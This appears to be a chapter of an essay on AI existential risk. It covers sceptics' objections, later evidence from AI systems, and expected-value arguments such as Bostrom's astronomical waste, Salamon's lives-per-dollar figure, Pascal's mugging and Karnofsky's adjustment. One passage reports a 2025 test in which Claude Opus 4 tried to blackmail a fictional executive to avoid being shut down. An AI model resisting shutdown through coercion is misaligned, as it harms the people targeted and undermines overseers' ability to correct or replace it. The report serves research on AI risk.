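Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50% chance of improving itself rapidly if it arrives. She puts the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe at 40% if it improves rapidly and 10% if it improves slowly. If we ignore any delay between AGI's arrival and the catastrophe, her estimate of the total risk this century is 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 15%. The table shows how that estimate changes if one of the sceptics persuades her.

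| What she now accepts | Change | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 15% |
| AGI is far off (Allen and Greaves, Brooks, Ng) | Chance of AGI falls from 60% to 10% | 2.5% |
| Rapid self-improvement is unlikely (Hanson, the AAAI panel) | Its chance falls from 50% to 2% | 6.4% |
| Harmful goals are unlikely (Goertzel) | Both chances of catastrophe fall to a tenth | 1.5% |
| All three | All of the above | 0.1% |

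Hanson's objection lowers her estimate least because she still sees some danger in slow progress. Anyone who thinks slow progress is safe would lower their estimate much more. Karnofsky's tools would reduce the chance of catastrophe in both cases if people built them first and used them well.

The objections about timing apply to the Oxford poll's 5%, which had a deadline, but not to the 18% from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Doubts about assigning numbers are a reason to replace a single figure such as 15% with a wide range, not to raise or lower it.

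### What later systems have tested

The complexity brake has not stopped AI as Allen and Greaves expected it to. Companies built systems with a broad range of abilities by training large networks on text and other data, while the brain remained poorly understood. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI researchers have also brought their forecasts of HLMI forward by almost twenty years since AI Impacts' first survey. It is too early to judge the 2045 forecast that Allen and Greaves disputed, or Brooks's claim about the next few hundred years.

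Hanson was right that knowledge would spread. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason through problems at length in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one in January 2025, with weights that were free to download. Much of the progress has also come from applying more data and computing power to an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked the idea of buying a supercomputer and running the best available neural network on it as a way to avoid understanding intelligence. But his default disaster scenario began with researchers who had only shallow insights, so the method's success makes his warning no less relevant.

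Nobody has yet seen a foom, but this is weak evidence against one, since Yudkowsky expected it only after an AI passed some threshold. AI has begun to contribute to its own development. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its program AlphaEvolve had sped up a calculation used to train the company's Gemini models, on which AlphaEvolve runs, cutting their training time by 1%. AI systems have since taken on more AI research. It is still unclear whether such gains will build on one another faster than new obstacles appear.

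The evidence about goals is mixed. Language models learn a lot about human values from what people write, and usually interpret a request as its author meant it, so they are very different from the randomly chosen minds in Goertzel's first premise. But a model can know what people value without acting on it. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that a fictional executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though the experimenters had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being shut down. This was the kind of experiment Goertzel recommended. It shows that harmful behaviour can appear without malicious builders, but it doesn't establish what a much more capable system would do.

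Karnofsky was partly right about the order of events, since chatbots that only answered questions became popular before agents did. But that safer stage was short, and by 2025 the leading companies were selling agents that could browse the web and write and run programs, much as Branwen had predicted.

Nobody can use a system to test the claim that the danger can't be quantified. But more evidence has not brought agreement, and researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey were almost evenly split over whether the risk was at least 10%.

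## Calculations of expected value built on small probabilities

Some advocates thought that reducing the risk from AI would be worthwhile even if the sceptics' low estimates were right. Extinction would prevent so many future lives, they reasoned, that even a tiny cut in the risk would be worth more than almost any other good deed. They measured this by expected value, which makes a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 lives worth as much as saving 5 for certain.

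### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the idea that an advanced civilisation could support people with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives. He got a much larger number by supposing that people would live as software. A star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second and a human brain might need 10¹⁷, so each century of delay would lose 10³⁸ potential lives.

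Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of never settling space matters more than settling it sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and every year of it would be equally good. A delay of 50 years would lose 50 of those years, but a failure to settle would lose the whole billion. Cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to about 10 million years. Yudkowsky wanted to hurry in 1999, which was consistent with this argument only because he believed that moving fast was also safer.

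The argument assumes that creating more happy people is good. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which only people who exist now, or will exist whatever we do, matter morally. On that view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom thought this made extinction comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He added that some people then alive might survive to enjoy the settled future, and he thought it unwise to put the chance of this below about 1%. They would have to live long enough to see it, though, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh speed against safety.

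### The 10¹⁶ example

In 2013 Bostrom made the argument without assuming space travel or software minds. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, each living about a century, it has room for 10¹⁶ more lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or 100 million expected lives.

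This calculation depends only on the absolute reduction in risk. Lowering a risk from 10% to 9.999999% saves as many expected lives as lowering one from 0.1% to 0.099999%, which is why the exact probability seemed not to matter.

Bostrom's other example used 10⁵² lives, most of them lived in software. He gave that number only a 1% chance of being right and supposed a reduction in existential risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He put the benefit at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs multiply to 10³⁰. This error of a factor of ten billion doesn't change his conclusion, which depends much more on two assumptions behind the numbers.

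The expected number of lives saved depends partly on a moral assumption about whether future people count. If they do, reducing existential risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 100 million expected lives, but if only the seven billion people alive in 2013 count, it saves 70. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky said that he did not consider causing a life to exist equal in value to saving one, though he thought the difference was less than a factor of ten. Karnofsky replied that any guess at the number of future lives was very speculative, and that it was debatable whether to use a multiplier at all to compare creating a life with saving one.

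The other assumption is that humanity will be fairly safe once it gets past the present danger. If every century instead carried a 10% risk, people who survived this one could expect about ten more centuries, rather than ten million. At a billion lives per century, the future would hold about 10¹⁰ lives, and a one-off cut of 10⁻⁸ in the risk would save about 100 lives in expectation. The philosopher David Thorstad later developed this objection at length. It is strongest against pessimists, because the higher they think the risk will stay, the less they gain by surviving any one century. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could answer that a safe superintelligence would keep later risks low, but that is a further claim about what AI will do.

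### Matheny's price for a year of life

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny, who had trained in public health, compared the cost of preventing extinction with ordinary health spending, using asteroid defence as his example. He supposed that a $20 billion defence would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century, and that if humanity survived, ten billion people would be alive at any time for another 1.6 million years. On these assumptions, the defence would save an expected 8 billion years of life at $2.50 each. The cost would rise to $4,000 per year of life if humanity were certain to die out in a thousand years anyway. American health programmes commonly spend more than $100,000 to save a year of life.

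Matheny showed that a very small probability can justify a large expense even without numbers as extreme as Bostrom's. He also chose a danger that has left physical evidence, so both the risk and the effect of a defence can be calculated.

But the result depends heavily on how much future years count. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the whole future of ten billion people is worth only about 33 years of their present lives, and Matheny's price rises to about $120,000. At the same rate, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about four months, not 10 million years. Bostrom had written that his argument holds with some discounting, but it fails at a constant rate that high. Many philosophers reject such a rate for human welfare, as Stern did.

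### Salamon's eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in the last talk of the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. She used only the people then alive. A LessWrong user repeated her inputs in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*:

| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds AI, before anything else ends humanity | 80% |
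| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% |
| People manage to create safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves humanity | 30% |

The product is 7.7%, which Salamon gave as 7%. Multiplying 7% by about 7 billion people gives 490 million expected lives. She told the audience that this came to something like 800 lives for every $100 of funding, or every half day of work. Eight lives per dollar implies that she divided the total by about $60 million.

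A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who found such estimates absurd, mistook the 7% for the chance that AI would end the world. The actual estimate of the danger was much higher. The first two inputs give a 64% chance that AI would kill everyone if nobody created safeguards. If there is a 40% chance that people create safeguards, and the safeguards always work, the chance of disaster is still 38%.

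In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, her opening talk at the same summit, Salamon supported the second input with the Singularity Institute's usual argument about goals and resources. She had less support for the fourth input, the effect of research, because nobody had tried to make a superhuman AI safe, so there was no record of how often such work succeeds. The price per life also assumes that every $100 does equal good. If the most useful research gets money first, an extra $100 does less good than the average $100.

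The inputs are multiplied together, so making any one of them ten times smaller changes the result by the same factor. If the chance that current work saves humanity is 3% instead of 30%, the cost of saving a life rises from about 13 cents to $1.25.

| Inputs made ten times smaller | Chance that current work saves everyone | Expected lives | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 490 million | $0.13 |
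| One | 0.7% | 49 million | $1.25 |
| Two | 0.07% | 4.9 million | $12.50 |
| All four | 0.0007% | 49,000 | $1,250 |

Even the figure in the last row is similar to GiveWell's estimates at the time for the best health charities, which ranged from under $1,000 to about $1,600 per life saved. This somewhat supports Salamon's remark that the bargain seemed robust, although she also told the audience not to trust the calculation too much.

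The table leaves out the possibility that the work does harm, and adjusting the price per life would not correct for this. The LessWrong user thought there was a 20% chance that intelligence was "clean", so that designers could prove things about an AI, and a 60% chance that it was "messy" and they would have to experiment. He feared that helping the institute with clean AI, while it discouraged work on the messy kind, would leave nobody trying to make messy AI safe. By his figures, the institute's work would lower the risk by 20% of 7%, or 1.4 percentage points, through the clean case. If it also raised the risk by 3 points in the messy case, that would add 60% of 3, or 1.8 points. The net effect would be a 0.4-point increase in risk, or 28 million expected deaths.

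The Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* agreed with her that people should put much more effort into AI, but said she should have counted the welfare of the AIs themselves. When the Singularity Institute (2011) asked for donations, with a target of $250,000, one reader said he would give it his money if the figure of eight lives per dollar was true. At that rate, reaching the target would have saved two million lives. Another reader replied that a rough calculation with a result like that was probably wrong.

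Kruel later described Salamon's figure as the number of lives saved per dollar given to MIRI. Readers objected that she had estimated the value of making AI safe, and that MIRI's work was only one way of pursuing that goal. Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's director, thought the estimate was far less robust than she had claimed. Salamon agreed, and said the question seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009 and that her estimate was now lower, though still high.

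### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had already noticed that this style of reasoning could go badly wrong. In a 2007 post he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but a person can describe an enormous number in a few symbols, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the story's plausibility shrinks. Anyone who multiplies the number of victims by the probability that the threat is real will pay if the number is large enough. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. He thought paying was clearly a mistake but had no satisfactory explanation of why.

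Bostrom turned Pascal's mugging into a short dialogue in 2009. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he offers Pascal a reward for handing over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which makes handing over the wallet worth about 100 expected days to Pascal, and he does so. In a footnote to his 2013 paper, Bostrom listed extremely small probabilities among the unresolved problems for this kind of ethics. He offered reducing existential risk as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

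Each way to stop small probabilities of huge outcomes from dominating an expected value calculation has a drawback. People could ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million, but someone who ignored a million independent one-in-a-million dangers would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one of them. People could instead cap the value of any outcome, but near the cap, saving another billion lives would add almost no value.

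Hanson suggested a third way, arguing that few people can ever be able to decide the fate of *N* others, so the starting probability of being one of them should fall roughly in proportion to *N*. This would stop the mugger, because each increase in the threat would make it proportionally less likely to be true. It would also cancel most of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, by reasoning much like the doomsday argument. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that, with a large enough *N*, the penalty would outweigh any evidence a person could ever see, even if the mugger tore open the sky to prove his powers.

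### Karnofsky's adjustment

In an August 2011 blog post, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell explained why he would not take a figure like eight lives saved per dollar literally, even if its author was unbiased. He argued that a donor should treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what the donor already knows about how much good donations usually do. The rougher the estimate, the less it should change the donor's view.

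If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the combination is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Here *m* is the prior's average, *s* is its standard deviation (a measure of spread), *x* is the new estimate, and *e* is the standard deviation of that estimate's error. Suppose a donor believes that $1,000 usually saves about one life, with a standard deviation of two lives. Salamon's figure for the same money would be 8,000 lives.

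| Claimed lives per $1,000 | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.0005 |
| 8,000 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 4,000.5 |

In the first three rows, the error is as large as the claim, so the donor finds the claim of 8,000 lives less persuasive than the claim of 3. Such a rough estimate contains almost no information. The mugger gets nothing for the same reason, since he can raise the number but can't supply better evidence for it.

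The best reply to Karnofsky is that the size of the adjustment depends on the shape of the prior. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of two, an effect of 8,000 lives is practically impossible. Yet some projects do far more good than most. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost about $300 million and has saved many millions of lives. A donor could instead allow for errors of a factor of ten in both the prior and the estimate, and apply the formula to the logarithms. The adjusted estimate would then be the square root of 8,000, or about 89 lives for $1,000. That is a large reduction, but about $11 a life would still be extremely cheap.

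Karnofsky's method therefore shows that Salamon's conclusion needed better evidence about her inputs, especially the effect of research, but not that work on AI risk is a poor use of money. He again expressed distrust of such estimates in his 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute, where he also argued for tool AI.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a related problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were concerned with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was minute, but that was the chance if their argument was sound. If *A* means that the argument is sound and *X* is the disaster, the full probability is:

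P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The second term can be much larger than the first. In the earlier example of super-volcanoes, allowing for a possible mistake in the analysis raised the estimated risk more than thirtyfold. Bostrom relied on this work for his 2013 warning about very small estimates.

The correction affects low estimates of AI risk much more than high ones. Nilsson gave extinction a 0.01% chance. If there is a 5% chance that his reasoning was flawed, and the true risk in that case is 5%, the total rises to about 0.26%, about 26 times his figure. Salamon gave an 80% chance that AI without safeguards would kill everyone. Even if there is a 50% chance that her argument is flawed, and the true risk in that case is 5%, her figure only falls to about 43%.

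The same reasoning also undermines claims to have reduced a risk very slightly. Suppose a charity calculates that its work cuts existential risk by 10⁻⁸, but there is a 1% chance that it has misunderstood the problem and is raising the risk by 10⁻⁵. The expected harm is 10⁻⁷, ten times the expected benefit. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the charity's apparent gain of 100 million lives becomes a net loss of about 900 million. The charity could answer that it might equally have underestimated its benefits. The two kinds of mistake would cancel if they were equally likely and equally large, but nobody can measure either to within one part in a hundred million.

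### Whether the probabilities were tiny

Yudkowsky's main reply was that he did not argue this way. In 2013 he disowned any case for work on existential risk that multiplied a tiny probability by a huge stake. He did not think the chance of disaster through AI was tiny, and he thought that if one danger had only a minute chance of deciding humanity's fate, there would be a likelier one to work on instead. Bostrom, too, had reported typical estimates of 10–20% for existential risk this century, so he used 10⁻⁸ to illustrate how small a reduction in risk would be enough, not to estimate what people could achieve.

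The reply holds for the risk itself, but a single donation can still have only a tiny effect. By Salamon's figures, a $100 donation lowered the chance of extinction by about one in nine million. A vote in a national election may be no more likely to decide the result, but few people call voting a Pascal's mugging, because millions of votes together certainly decide the election. The donation is comparable only if the whole $60 million would have had about a 7% chance of saving humanity.

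Later writers removed future generations from the argument. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within his lifetime was enough to justify prioritizing it, and that talk of the distant future was a distraction. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, noted that American policymakers value a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person. Spread over two decades, that sum could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how well the spending worked.

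If the calculation counts only living people, the probability matters again. Suppose seven billion people are alive and a $1 billion programme would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI, whatever that risk is.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Nilsson) | 7,000 | $143,000 |
| 1% (Hanson, for sudden takeover by one AI) | 700,000 | $1,430 |
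| 5% (median of the 2008 Oxford poll) | 3.5 million | $286 |
| 38% (implied by Salamon's inputs) | 27 million | $37 |

A donor who could save a life for $1,500 through a health charity would reject the programme on Nilsson's estimate, consider the two about equally good on Hanson's, and prefer the programme on the Oxford median. A government that values lives at $10 million would accept it in every row. If the donor also counts 10¹⁶ future lives, the programme costs about 10 cents a life even on Nilsson's estimate. The exact probability therefore matters to anyone who doesn't already accept Bostrom's assumptions about the future.

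The one-hundredth is an invented figure, and donors need an estimate of that too. A commenter on Nanda's post *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* replied that a 1% risk is not enough without a good plan for lowering it. The commenter wrote that even people in the field disagree about whether most safety research lowers the risk from AI, and that many believe incautious work would raise it.
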